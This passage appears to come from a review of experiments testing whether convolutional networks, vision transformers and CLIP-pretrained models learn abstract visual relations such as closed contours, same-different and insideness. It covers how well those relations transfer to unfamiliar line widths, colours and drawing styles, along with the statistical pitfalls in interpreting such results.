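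A dashing test could keep the number of gaps at 20 and widen each gap from less than a pixel to 8 pixels. Accuracy should fall as soon as the filters can detect the gaps if the network has learned that any break makes a contour open, but should stay high at first if the network tolerates short breaks. Colour needs more care, because a series from black to white passes through the background grey, where the lines disappear and no system can do better than chance. Comparing brightnesses equally far from the background, such as 58 and 178, would show whether the network has trouble with faint lines or with reversed contrast.

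Changing one property at a time helps identify which change caused a failure. The triple line needs at least one control, a plain black line 4.5 pixels wide, to show the effect of the extra width without the white centre. Binarisation needs a soft-edged line of the same average width as a control. An image collection listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms similarly isolates contrast by pairing line drawings, silhouettes and contours of objects with inverted versions.

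Biscione and colleagues make the general case for such manipulations. They point out that when the shape and texture of objects are correlated, a network that uses texture can still predict the responses of a visual system that uses shape. Their toolbox lets researchers regenerate image sets with a chosen stroke colour, background and image size. This removes much of the work of making matched variants, though researchers still have to decide which properties to hold constant.

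A legibility check tests whether the network's features still carry the information needed for the answer. One can freeze the earlier layers and train a new, simple classifier on their responses to images of the variant. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* describes this method for contour detection, with linear classifiers on successive layers of a pre-trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. If a new classifier could separate closed from open contours in thick lines, the frozen network would have failed to use information it still had. If it could not, the early layers might have lost the information, or might carry it in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

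Success on this check wouldn't show that the original network had the concept, because the new classifier learns from labelled images of the variant and might use a cue that the original network didn't. Fine-tuning a second copy of the network on thick lines from the start would test whether the design can solve the task at all with such images. Neither procedure can replace the test of the frozen network, but both help estimate how likely a network with the concept would be to pass that test.

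People should also confirm the labels, preferably with unlimited time and no feedback, since feedback would teach them the experimenters' rule. It matters whether they call a dashed outline closed before anyone tells them to ignore the small gaps. Researchers may also want to know what people learn from the same examples as the network. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, people saw the same training displays as the networks and then took the tests on new kinds of display.

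People who inspect the images can also catch mistakes in the drawing program or its description. For the curved contours, the preprint gives a radius of 25 to 50 pixels, to which two waves with heights of 15 to 45 pixels each add bulges and dents. Taken literally, these numbers allow the radius to fall below zero, so that the line passes through the centre and crosses itself. An "open" contour could then enclose an area despite its gap. The heights probably refer to the larger canvas, which would make them about 4 to 11 pixels in the final image and keep the radius positive. The network's high scores on the solid curves also suggest that the images were sound. A quick look through a few dozen of them could settle the question.

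## The same kind of test applied to same-different and inside-outside judgements

The closed-contour network generalised to new shapes but not to new kinds of line. Other groups have run similar tests on whether two objects are the same, whether a point lies inside a contour, and which of two polygons has more sides. In most of these studies, networks that did very well on images like those they were trained on did much worse on images drawn differently. However, the changes that reduced performance were not always changes to the line, which affects how the failures should be interpreted.

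### The dispute over the same-different task

In the *same-different task*, a network decides whether two objects in an image are the same. Much of the research uses the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. Its images show black outlines on a white background. In the first problem, the correct answer is "same" if two random shapes are identical apart from their position.

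Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained small networks with two, four or six convolutional layers on all 23 problems. The networks did worse on same-different problems than on problems about spatial relations, such as whether the largest of three objects lies between the other two. To compare the two kinds of problem on equal terms, the researchers then labelled one set of images in two ways. Each image contained small square patterns of pixels. One label gave whether the patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically, and the other gave whether any two of them matched. A network with four convolutional layers quickly learned to classify the arrangement in every condition. When the images were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the training runs on the same-different task never rose above chance, despite 20 million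 training images.

Ricci and colleagues concluded that the networks solved the task by rote memorisation, and their results suggest that the networks memorised arrangements of the objects in particular. The task became harder when larger images allowed more arrangements, but not when larger patterns allowed far more versions of each object. The researchers therefore proposed that the networks learn filters that subtract one region of the image from another, with a separate filter for each arrangement. A network that works this way still compares the two objects, even though it relies on memorised arrangements.

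Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) argued in *Not-So-CLEVR* that feedforward networks, which process an image in a single pass from input to output, struggle to learn abstract visual relations. They also found that a *Siamese network*, which receives the two objects through separate channels, learned these relations easily.

In the article that reported their closed-contour experiment, Funke and colleagues also replied to the earlier work on same-different judgements. They pointed out that the earlier networks had at most six layers, and showed that a ResNet-50 exceeded 90% accuracy on the SVRT same-different task. This was good evidence against the claim that feedforward networks need extra mechanisms to learn the task at all. But as Quanta Magazine (2021) noted, they did not test the network on images from outside the SVRT, so their result does not show whether the network had learned what "same"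 means.

### Nine other ways to draw the same relation

Puebla and Bowers (2022) ran the missing test in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* They trained ten copies of a ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet, on 28,000 images from the first SVRT problem. They then tested the frozen networks on 5,600 new images of the same kind and 5,600 from each of nine other sets, which kept the rule but changed how the images were drawn.

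They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the decision threshold and is 0.5 for random guessing. The table gives the range in which the average AUC fell for the ResNet-50 and for a *relation network*, which compares the features at every pair of image positions.

| Image set | Objects | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Irregular polygons | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
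| Regular | Regular polygons | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Open | Irregular polygons with one side missing | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Wider line | Irregular polygons, lines two pixels wide instead of one | 0.7 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Scrambled | Regular polygons; in a "different" pair, one is cut up and its pieces displaced | 0.7 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Random colour | Irregular polygons, with a random line colour in each image | Below 0.7 | Below 0.7 |
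| Filled | Irregular polygons filled with black | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Lines | Bent lines made of two open squares | Below 0.7 | Below 0.7 |
| Arrows | Arrows with one or two heads | Below 0.7 | Below 0.7 |

Both designs had an AUC above 0.9 on new images of the same kind as the training images. If the outputs for the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 82% at the best threshold, 0.8 to about 72% and 0.7 to about 64%. The range from 0.7 to 0.8, which Puebla and Bowers call "acceptable", is therefore closer to guessing than the label suggests.

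The study isolates the effects of line width, colour and fill better than the closed-contour suite does. Its wider-line, random-colour and filled sets use the same drawing procedure as the irregular set, with one property changed in each. The ResNet-50 did well on the irregular polygons, so its lower scores on the other three sets must come from the changed property. Of these three sets, the relation network again did worst on random colour, although some of the colours may have been so pale that the lines were hard to see.

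The failures on lines and arrows need another explanation. In these sets, the two objects in a "different" pair have the same parts, arranged differently. For example, both bent lines contain two open squares, but the squares join on opposite sides. The original training images hardly ever contained such pairs, because two random shapes usually differ in their parts as well. The rules "same parts" and "same shape" therefore both fit the training images, and a network that had learned "same parts" would fail on lines and arrows. This is an inference from the design, and Puebla and Bowers did not test it.

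Changing the network's depth made little difference to the overall pattern. A ResNet-152, with about three times as many layers, did better than the ResNet-50 on wider lines and filled shapes but worse on scrambled ones. Pre-training on human sketches instead of photographs did not help much either.

### More varied training

Thin black outlines of random shapes may be too narrow a training set for any network to learn a general rule. Puebla and Bowers tested this by training networks on nine of their ten sets and testing them on the tenth. The relation network now scored above 0.8 on every left-out set except lines and arrows. It did so even on random colours, although none of its nine training sets varied the colour.

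In another experiment, the networks learned same-different only on the original shapes, but they also learned to judge, on all ten sets, whether the lower object was to the right or left of the upper one. After this training, the ResNets scored below 0.7 only on lines and arrows. Seeing coloured and filled shapes in the position task seems to have let the networks apply to them a comparison they had learned on black outlines. If so, the earlier failures on colour and fill were at least partly failures to process unfamiliar drawings, and were weaker evidence that the networks had not learned the concept than they first appeared.

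The benefit depended on which second task the networks learned. When they learned to identify which of the ten sets an image came from, their same-different scores were worse than with the position task. With set identification, the relation network scored above 0.8 only on the original shapes.

The low scores on lines are harder to blame on the training images. In the leave-one-out experiment, these images included arrows and scrambled polygons, for which the rule "same parts" often gives the wrong answer. Learning how the parts were arranged would therefore have helped in training, yet all the networks scored below 0.7 on lines. Combining this training with the position task, which included the lines themselves, did not raise the score above 0.7.

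Finally, Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on all ten sets and tested them on four new ones. Same-different scores were between 0.7 and 0.8 for rectangles, and below 0.7 for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The connected squares are the bent lines from the training images with one horizontal stroke added. The networks still judged relative position almost perfectly on all four new sets, so they could at least locate the objects. They erred mainly by calling different objects the same.

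These scores would be easier to interpret with human data, which the study did not collect. Two rectangles might differ by only 4 pixels in a side that is 16 to 64 pixels long, and people could easily miss that at a glance. A hard-to-see difference is a much less convincing explanation for the scores on the connected circles, where the large and small circles swap places.

Puebla and Bowers trained Siamese networks on irregular polygons, and these networks also scored below 0.7 on lines and scrambled polygons, even though each object was in its own image. When the networks were trained on all nine redrawn sets, however, their score on connected squares rose above 0.8, so part of the difficulty with connected squares was finding and separating the objects.

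### How far the failures generalise

Puebla and Bowers concluded in 2022 that current deep convolutional networks could not learn the relations "same" and "different". The *Quanta* article, also published in Nautilus as *Same or Different?* (2021), had already reported disagreement about such claims. In it, Puebla called it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem alone, though they might be part of a solution. Funke agreed that his results suggested the networks were still not generalising the concept, but advised great care before claiming that deep convolutional networks in general cannot learn it. Adam Santoro, a researcher at DeepMind, said that networks can in principle approximate any function, and that it is up to researchers to find the conditions under which they learn it.

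Funke's caution is justified because the experiments test particular networks after particular training, and the leave-one-out results show that a change in training can turn a failure into a pass. Tartaglini and colleagues later reported much wider transfer after other kinds of pre-training. Puebla's view is a prediction about what more data and better training will achieve. The failures on lines and connected squares make that prediction reasonable but don't prove it.

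Nautilus also reports that increasing the line width from one pixel to two often reduced performance from near perfect to barely above chance. The drop was smaller in the 2022 results, with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 for the ResNet-50 and above 0.8 for the relation network.

### Networks designed to separate objects

In Puebla and Bowers (2024), *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, the researchers turned to *object-centric* networks, which use attention to separate the objects in an image from one another and from the background. A network that represents each object separately might find it easier to learn a relation that holds for any objects. The study compared six such networks with a ResNet-50 on four tasks:

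- Match-to-sample: which of two shapes is the same as a third?
- Same-different: are two shapes the same?
- Second-order same-different: do two pairs show the same relation, so that both are "same" pairs or both are "different" pairs?
- Relational match-to-sample: which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third pair?

The researchers trained each network on a task with SVRT shapes, then tested it on 13 out-of-distribution sets, the nine earlier ones and the four added at the end of the 2022 study. The table shows the mean accuracy over the 13 sets. Guessing would give 50% on every task. An asterisk marks networks that did not reach high accuracy even on new images of the kind they were trained on.

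| Network | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order same-different | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 62.6% |
| GAMR (moves attention from place to place and stores the results) | 81.2% | 79.8% | 72.3% | 69.2% |
| OCRA (processes a series of glimpses) | 86.4% | 75.9% | 60.7%* | 55.5%* |
| OCRAbs (compares pairs of separated objects) | 83.4% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 62.5%* |
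| CLIP-ViT (vision transformer pre-trained with CLIP) | 72.2% | 72.7% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| RViT (vision transformer applied repeatedly) | 81.7% | 67.5% | 49.8%* | 50.0%* |
| SA-RN (separates objects, then applies a relation network) | 81.7% | 67.2% | 50.0%* | 50.0%* |

The object-centric networks had a clear advantage on match-to-sample, but the advantage shrank as the tasks became more complex. Accuracy also varied widely between sets, which the averages don't show. On same-different, the ResNet-50 scored above 90% on irregular and open polygons, so its average on the other 11 sets was at most about 65%.

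This study reports accuracy instead of AUC, so some of the same-different errors may come from a badly placed threshold. A bad threshold is unlikely to explain the errors in match-to-sample, where the ResNet-50 averaged only 65.1%, because the answer is "left" or "right" and thicker or coloured lines should not bias a network's outputs towards one side.

Puebla and Bowers also estimated which pixels influenced each network's answer. For most of the object-centric networks, these pixels lay mainly on the objects, even in unfamiliar drawings. These networks had evidently learned to find the objects, so their remaining errors must have come largely from how they represented or compared them.

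An appendix to the study describes a network that passed every variant by checking whether two whole images were identical, pixel by pixel. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network receives two objects as separate images. When both objects were centred, it learned the same-different task and generalised perfectly to all the out-of-distribution sets. When the objects appeared at random positions, it could not learn the task. The researchers then gave the trained network pairs of images filled with random noise. Its estimated probability of "same" was almost 1 for identical images, but fell to almost 0 when they inverted a single pixel in one of them. Comparing pixels gives the right answer for centred objects of any colour, width or shape, so further test sets of that kind could not have shown that the network relied on it.

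### Enclosure and number of sides

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* extends these tests to two more relations and compares the networks with people. Nicholas Baker and his colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers, both pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives the networks' accuracy after all their weights were fine-tuned.

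| Task and test images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Same-different:** training shapes in new positions and sizes | 82.2% | 56.0% |
| New shapes from the same procedure | 58% | 45% |
| Rectangles | 50% | 50% |
| **Enclosure:** new images of the training kind | 74.0% | 99.8% |
| More complex outlines | 63% | 76.7% |
| Squares | 65% | 59.7% |
| Larger outlines | 57% | 60.0% |
| **Number of sides:** new images of the training kind | 99.7% | 100% |
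| Polygons with twice as many sides | 50% | 50% |

The same-different experiment is the least informative of the three. The ResNet-50 barely learned the training task, so its failure on other shapes is unsurprising. AlexNet learned the task to some extent, but its 20,000 training images contained only 20 different shapes, at different positions and sizes. Its accuracy fell to 58% on new shapes generated by the same procedure, which suggests that it had memorised features of the original 20. The shapes in the SVRT images are generated at random, which makes such memorisation much harder.

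In the enclosure task, the network had to decide whether a red dot lay inside or outside the only closed contour in an image that also contained 22 open fragments. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.8% to about 60% on squares, much as it did in the closed-contour task, but here the shape of the contour had changed rather than the width or colour of the line. Early filters specialised in one kind of line are therefore a less plausible explanation, and the failure is stronger evidence that the network had not learned a general rule for enclosure. Each test set had only 60 images, so the standard error near 60% is about 6 percentage points. The scores on squares and larger outlines are hard to distinguish from guessing, but the 76.7% on more complex outlines is clearly better than chance.

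Baker and his colleagues suspected that AlexNet answered "inside" whenever the dot was close to a contour. Its low score with larger outlines fitted this idea, since a dot inside a large outline can be far from the line. They checked by moving the dot across an image and recording the answer at each position. AlexNet answered "inside" almost everywhere within the closed contour, but also in several regions outside it that had no obvious relation to the nearby fragments. This gave little support to the proximity idea, and the cue AlexNet used remained unknown.

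In the third task, one of two polygons contained a red dot, and the network had to decide whether that polygon had more or fewer sides than the other. Training used polygons with three to five sides, and the test used six, eight and ten. Both networks' accuracy fell to 50%. After training that adjusted all its weights, AlexNet classified every test image as "more".

Baker and his colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned the angles of the corners. In training, a dot in a pentagon, with corners of 108 degrees, always meant "more", and a dot in a triangle, with corners of 60 degrees, always meant "fewer". This explanation is plausible, but a badly placed threshold could also make a network give only one answer and score 50%. Every test polygon had more sides than any training polygon, which could have shifted all the outputs towards "more". They do not report scores with a new threshold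 or an AUC, so the failure is weaker evidence than the complete loss of accuracy suggests. The same applies to AlexNet's result on rectangles, which it always classified as "same".

People learned each task from 150 examples with feedback. They then took the tests on new images without feedback, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the end of training on any test. The groups were small, with six people for same-different, six for enclosure and twelve for the number of sides, so the study could have missed a modest drop. One person did well in training on the number of sides but showed little transfer, which would fit a shortcut such as memorising which combinations of polygons belonged to which category.

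### When a network can represent the rule but does not learn it

A network might fail such tests because no setting of its weights could carry out the rule. In an early study, *Can Deep Learning Learn the Principle of Closed Contour Detection?*, Zhang, Watkins and Kenyon (2018) argued from difficult cases that convolutional networks eventually fail when the images vary too much. They thought the task required lateral interactions, in which units in the same layer influence each other. The 99.95% that Funke and colleagues later achieved shows that a network without such connections can do very well on at least one family of drawings.

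Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, distinguished what a network can represent from what it learns. Their networks received an image of one closed curve and had to label every pixel not on the curve as inside or outside. The researchers proved that networks of two common designs, at practical sizes, can do this exactly for any curve.

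One proof uses the fact that a straight path from a pixel to the image border crosses the curve an odd number of times if the pixel is inside, and an even number if it is outside. The other uses *flood filling*. Starting at the border, the network marks pixels as outside, spreads this label to neighbouring pixels step by step, and stops at the curve. A *recurrent network*, which applies the same operation repeatedly, can do this with a very simple rule:

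h(new) = σ(q(S − 5X − ½)).

Here *h* is 1 for a pixel marked as outside and 0 otherwise, *S* is the sum of the current *h* values of the pixel and its four neighbours, and *X* is 1 for a pixel on the curve and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps large positive numbers to values near 1 and large negative numbers to values near 0, and *q* is a large constant. One marked neighbour is enough to make the bracket positive for a pixel off the curve, so the outside label spreads until it reaches the curve, where subtracting 5 always makes the bracket negative.

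In practice, training rarely produced such a solution. Villalobos and colleagues generated three families of curves: polygons drawn around a centre, spirals, and rectangles with deep notches. Several networks labelled nearly all images correctly when the test curves came from the training family, but did not generalise to other families. Adding a second family to the training images did not always help. DeepLabv3+, a network for dividing photographs into regions, labelled only 2.18% of the notched-rectangle images entirely correctly after fine-tuning on the other two families. This measure is strict because one wrong pixel makes the whole image count as an error. The network did label most pixels correctly on the families it had trained on.

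Training on small images produced a much more general solution. The researchers trained a recurrent network on random curves in 18 by 18 pixel images, which need fewer repetitions of the operation than larger ones, and then tested it at 42 by 42 pixels. It labelled at least 80% of the images in each of the three unfamiliar families without error. When trained on full-size images of the same random curves, it had labelled less than 40% of the spirals and notched rectangles without error. In the outputs displayed after each repetition, the outside label spread inwards from the border and stopped at the curve, as in flood filling. Together with the accuracy on new families, this is strong evidence that the network had learned a general method.

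An exact rule for insideness, such as the formula above, can still fail when the drawing changes. It works on a thicker curve, because the label still stops at the line. But if the colours are reversed so that *X* is 1 for the background and 0 for the curve, the label cannot spread through the background, and the network marks the whole background as inside. If the line has a gap of one pixel, the label spreads through it, and the network marks the interior as outside. A network with a provably correct method for solid black curves would therefore fail on white lines and dashed lines, two of the changes that made the closed-contour network fail.

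## Experiments that change the pre-training, the training images or the learning rule

When a network fails on unfamiliar drawings, the failure alone doesn't show whether its design or its training is at fault. Researchers can find out by keeping the design and changing the pre-training, the training images for the task, or the learning rule that adjusts the weights. If the same design then passes, the earlier failure was not a limit of the design. It is harder to tell what the network has learned, because richer training may include the kind of drawing that the test was meant to withhold.

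### Three kinds of pre-training

Tartaglini and colleagues varied the design, the pre-training and the training images of same-different networks together. They used four sets of objects:

- squiggles, which are random closed outlines like those of the SVRT, with lines thickened from one pixel to three
- handwritten characters
- shapes with colours and textures
- photographs of objects on a white background.

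Each set contained 1,600 objects, of which 1,200 appeared in training and 100 in the final test. A training set had 6,400 images, half of which showed two identical objects. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, starting from random weights, ImageNet pre-training or CLIP pre-training. They chose the training settings by accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images, so the other three sets did not influence the choice. Then they trained each network five times, froze it and tested it on all four sets.

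The table gives median accuracies after training on squiggles. The figures for the other sets are averages of the three medians.

| Pre-training | ResNet-50, new squiggles | ResNet-50, other sets | ViT-B/16, new squiggles | ViT-B/16, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet | 84.8% | 59.9% | 95.4% | 61.3% |
| CLIP | 97.7% | 83.9% | 99.6% | 97.8% |

With ImageNet pre-training, the ResNet and the vision transformer were about equally poor on the other sets. Replacing ImageNet with CLIP raised the ResNet's score by 24 percentage points and the transformer's by about 36, which put the transformer 14 points ahead. Most of the earlier failure therefore came from the training, although the design affected how much the better pre-training helped. The number of weights does not explain the difference between the designs, because a convolutional network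 with 89 million weights, slightly more than the ViT-B/16, averaged only about 54% on the other sets after ImageNet pre-training.

It is less clear which property of CLIP made the difference. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, compared with 1.2 million for the ImageNet ResNet and 14 million for the ImageNet transformer. Its images were also more varied, and its captions could contain phrases such as "two of". Tartaglini and colleagues mention all three differences as possible causes, but their experiment doesn't vary them separately.

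CLIP pre-training was not enough on its own. When the researchers froze the pre-trained transformer and trained only a linear classifier on its output, the classifier got 81.9% of new squiggle images right but only 51% to 56% of those in the other sets. The features that transferred must therefore have developed during fine-tuning. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) similarly finds that, in much simpler networks, how much the internal representations change during training is a central factor in whether the networks learn to judge equality.

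### Which training images led to transfer

The choice of training objects mattered as much as the pre-training. These are the median accuracies of the CLIP transformer:

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
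| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

(A fuller table in the appendix gives different figures for some cells. The largest difference is for characters to photographs, with 99.7% instead of 91.2%.)

Networks trained on the plainest images generalised most widely. Two different squiggles differ only in outline, so a network trained on them has to compare outlines, which also works for coloured objects. Two different coloured shapes also differ in colour and texture, and a network that compares only those cannot tell two objects apart when both are black lines.

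Some of the low scores are due to the decision threshold. The transformer trained on characters scored 55.3% on squiggles, but its AUC was 0.93, which corresponds to about 85% at the best threshold if the outputs are normally distributed, as assumed before. The transformer trained on photographs had an AUC of only 0.63 on squiggles, or about 59%. The CLIP ResNet trained on photographs also scored about 50% on squiggles, but its AUC was 0.83, or about 75%. So after training on photographs, the ResNet's outputs held more information about squiggles than the transformer's did, and the transformer's lead after squiggle training does not extend to every training set.

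Tartaglini and colleagues tried to remove all unintended cues by training the networks on pairs of squares filled with random noise, which have no outline, object or consistent texture. The transformer learned this task with 95.3% accuracy and then scored about 97% on coloured shapes and photographs, but only 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on squiggles. The researchers suggest that it used a shortcut that the noise images still allowed, which was to compare only small regions, such as two pixels in the corner of each square. This is enough for noise and for textured objects, but most small regions of a squiggle are empty.

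The number of different objects also matters. Tartaglini and colleagues report that a transformer with ImageNet pre-training needed at least 25,600 squiggle images with at least 1,024 different objects to reach high out-of-distribution accuracy. Its poor result in the table above, from 6,400 images, may therefore partly reflect too few examples. Adding more views of the same objects does not make up for having too few objects. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025), Siamese networks compared rotated objects almost perfectly if they had trained on those objects, even from new angles, but performed at chance on new objects.

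### What the best network learned

The CLIP transformer trained on squiggles passed most of the tests that earlier networks had failed. On the nine redrawn image sets of Puebla and Bowers, its AUC was perfect or nearly perfect for all but the lines and arrows sets. It succeeded with wider lines, random colours and filled shapes, although all its same-different training had used black outlines three pixels wide. In the same experiment, an ImageNet ResNet-50 again did poorly outside its training set. At least for the same-different task, a network can learn from one kind of line and transfer to others.

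A network could pass these sets by comparing pixels, since two "same" objects are always exact copies. To rule this out, the researchers made 1,024 realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table. The objects were rotated independently and seen from four camera angles, so two copies of the same mug have different pixels. CLIP transformers scored 80% to 90% with no further training, while the CLIP ResNets did not transfer reliably.

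This is good evidence against pixel comparison, but weaker evidence about shape. The 1,024 images show only 16 objects, in 16 different pairs, and the objects vary in colour and texture as well as shape. The transformers trained on coloured shapes and photographs also did well here, though they could not tell squiggles apart at all. Comparing colours could therefore have been enough for many of the pairs.

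The transformer failed on lines because it treated mirror images as the same. It answered "same" for every image in that set, and its AUC was below 0.5. The two objects in each "different" pair of lines are mirror images, so Tartaglini and colleagues made new test sets in which every "different" pair consisted of an object and its reflection. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% for squiggles, from 97.7% to 51.6% for characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% for photographs, almost entirely because the network called reflections "same".

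Two random squiggles are almost never mirror images, so the training images fit both the rule "identical" and the rule "identical or mirror images". The researchers suggest that pre-training may have favoured the looser rule, because it often includes flipped copies of images with the same label as the originals. The network had learned a relation that holds for many kinds of object, but not quite the one the experimenters intended. The same explanation may apply to earlier networks' failures on lines, though those networks answered less consistently.

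On four harder sets, the transformer answered "same" more than 99.9% of the time. Tartaglini and colleagues argue that it computes a rough similarity and compares this with a threshold that suits squiggles, which differ from each other more than two rectangles do, for example. The outputs partly support this, since the average output in favour of "same" for rectangles was 3.82 when they were the same and 3.45 when they weren't. However, the AUC for rectangles and straight lines was only slightly above chance, so a better threshold would have helped little. The network must also have had trouble detecting the small differences.

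### Why one trained network says little about a method

All these figures are medians of five training runs, so they don't show how much the runs differed. Four of the best network's five runs transferred well from squiggles to all three other sets, but the fifth did much worse on all three. The CLIP ResNet trained on characters also varied, with three good runs and two poor ones.

Tartaglini and colleagues report that the runs used the same design, pre-trained weights and training images, and differed only in the order in which the network received the images. This order apparently determined whether training produced a general solution or a narrower one.

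A test with thousands of images can measure a single network's performance very precisely. But testing whether a training method produces networks that learn a concept requires a sample of networks, and one run provides only one. Even if four of five runs succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the method's success rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

Comparing two methods by training one network with each is also unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method succeeds in 80% of runs and the other in 20%. The chance that only the better method's network succeeds is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. There is a 32% chance that both networks succeed or both fail, and a 4% chance that only the worse method's network succeeds.

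In the closed-contour experiment, Funke and colleagues describe one fine-tuned ResNet-50, so its failures on other line widths and colours are well established for that network. Another run with the training images in a different order might have failed on fewer variants, or on more. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) reports a similar spread between runs for networks that judged whether a square was complete. Near the image size at which accuracy collapsed, runs ranged from chance to nearly perfect accuracy.

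Reporting every run, as Tartaglini and colleagues do in their appendix, is better than reporting only the median, because when the runs fall into two groups, an average describes neither group.

### Changing the learning rule

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) changed only the learning rule. It used small convolutional networks with two, four or six convolutional layers, like those that had failed in the early same-different studies, and did not pre-train them. The images came from the first SVRT problem and the nine redrawn sets.

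Conventional training looks for weights θ that minimise the total error over all the sets:

L(θ) = Σ L_t(θ),

where L_t is the error on set *t*. *Meta-learning* trains a network to learn well from a few new examples. Gupta and colleagues used a version called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which presents the images in small groups called episodes. Each episode uses one image set and has two parts, a *support set* of 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled images and a *query set* of three further images. MAML then proceeds in two steps:

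1. Starting from θ, it adjusts a copy of the network to reduce the error on the support set. The new weights are φ_t = θ − α∇S_t(θ), where S_t is the error on the support set, ∇S_t(θ) is its gradient and α sets the size of the step.
2. It measures the error Q_t of the adjusted copy on the query set, and changes the original θ so that this error would be smaller next time.

The quantity to minimise is therefore Σ Q_t(φ_t). For a small step, a first-order approximation shows what this rewards:

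Q_t(φ_t) ≈ Q_t(θ) − α ∇Q_t(θ) · ∇S_t(θ).

The last term lowers the total when the two gradients point in similar directions, that is, when a change that helps with the support images also helps with the query images. Memorising particular support images doesn't help with the query images. Gupta and colleagues argue that the relation between two objects will help with new images, but that low-level features, such as the angles of one shape, rarely will.

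This argument has a gap because the support and query images of an episode come from the same set, so a cue that works throughout that set would help with both. The shared starting weights θ must work for all ten sets, which favours a common rule, but the step on the support set also lets the weights adjust to each set.

The change still had a large effect. With conventional training on the same images, the networks stayed close to 50% on most sets. One exception was the two-layer network, which reached 99% on scrambled polygons and 80% on lines. With MAML, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new images from all ten sets, across ten runs, while the two-layer network remained at chance on most of them. So the six-layer architecture could always represent a solution, but conventional training had failed to find it.

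To test transfer, the researchers held out each set in turn, trained a separate six-layer network on the other nine, and tested it on the held-out set. Accuracy was about 95% except on arrows, lines and scrambled polygons. Of these three, accuracy was lowest on lines, but it was consistently above chance.

Before producing these scores, each network very likely adjusted its weights on 4 to 10 labelled images of the left-out set. In the general procedure, the network trains on an episode's labelled support set before it classifies the query images. The leave-one-out test is described as using the same parameters as before, although the description doesn't repeat this training step.

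A test that gives a network up to ten labelled images in a new drawing style measures whether it can learn the relation in that style, whereas a frozen-network test measures whether the rule it already has works there. A training step on those images could make a considerable difference, because it can correct a badly placed threshold and change the filters that respond to an unfamiliar colour or line width. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with the lower scores of the ResNets that Puebla and Bowers tested, but those ResNets received no labelled images from the left-out set, so part of the gap may come from the extra examples.

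The result is still informative, because ten images are far too few to teach a network from scratch what "same" means, so most of what it used must have been in the starting weights. People also had practice trials with feedback when they first saw white lines in the closed-contour experiment, which makes MAML's test the closer parallel to theirs. Gupta and colleagues don't report three controls that would help to show how much the adaptation contributed: the score of θ before any adjustment, the score after practice on images from a different set, and the score of a conventionally trained ResNet after the same practice.

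### Photographs behind the contours

Funke and colleagues also changed the training images in the closed-contour task, hoping that a harder task would produce a more robust network. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the same drawings with ImageNet photographs in the background. The contrast of each photograph varied randomly from a uniform grey to the original image, so the network had to separate the lines from irrelevant content. They then tested the network on the variants at six levels of background contrast.

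In the text, they report only that generalisation "varied for some data sets" compared with the original network. The change clearly had some effect, but it was not a general cure for the failures.

Training on photographic backgrounds removes any dependence on a plain grey background, but it may strengthen the dependence on line style that made the original network fail. Photographs are full of edges of every width and colour that are irrelevant to the answer, while the contour and its flankers were still thin and black in every training image. A network could therefore pick out the contour and flankers by specialising even more in thin black lines. Varying the width and colour of the lines during training would address the original failures directly, but the corresponding variants would then become in-distribution tests.

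### Varied image styles in CLIP training

The original CLIP was trained on 400 million images, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from having already seen the relevant kinds of image. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained their own CLIP networks on mixtures of images they could control. They studied ordinary object recognition, but the method applies to any concept.

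The first training set was mostly natural photographs. Other sets added images in up to five more styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. The total number of images stayed about the same. Every network had to recognise the same categories in the style under test, choosing from all the categories in the collection. The table gives the results for sketches.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches of the tested categories |
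|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| The other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Sketches of some other answer categories | 19.2% |
| The other styles and sketches of some other answer categories | 28.1% |
| The other styles and sketches of categories that are not among the answers | 36.9% |
| The other styles and sketches of all the answer categories | 44.3% |

Changing the training images can raise the score from 19.5% to 44.3%. Adding images in varied styles, but no sketches, closed about 43% of that gap. Some of these images were clip art and doodles, which resemble sketches closely enough to teach the network some of the same things. The rest of the gap closed only when the network also trained on sketches.

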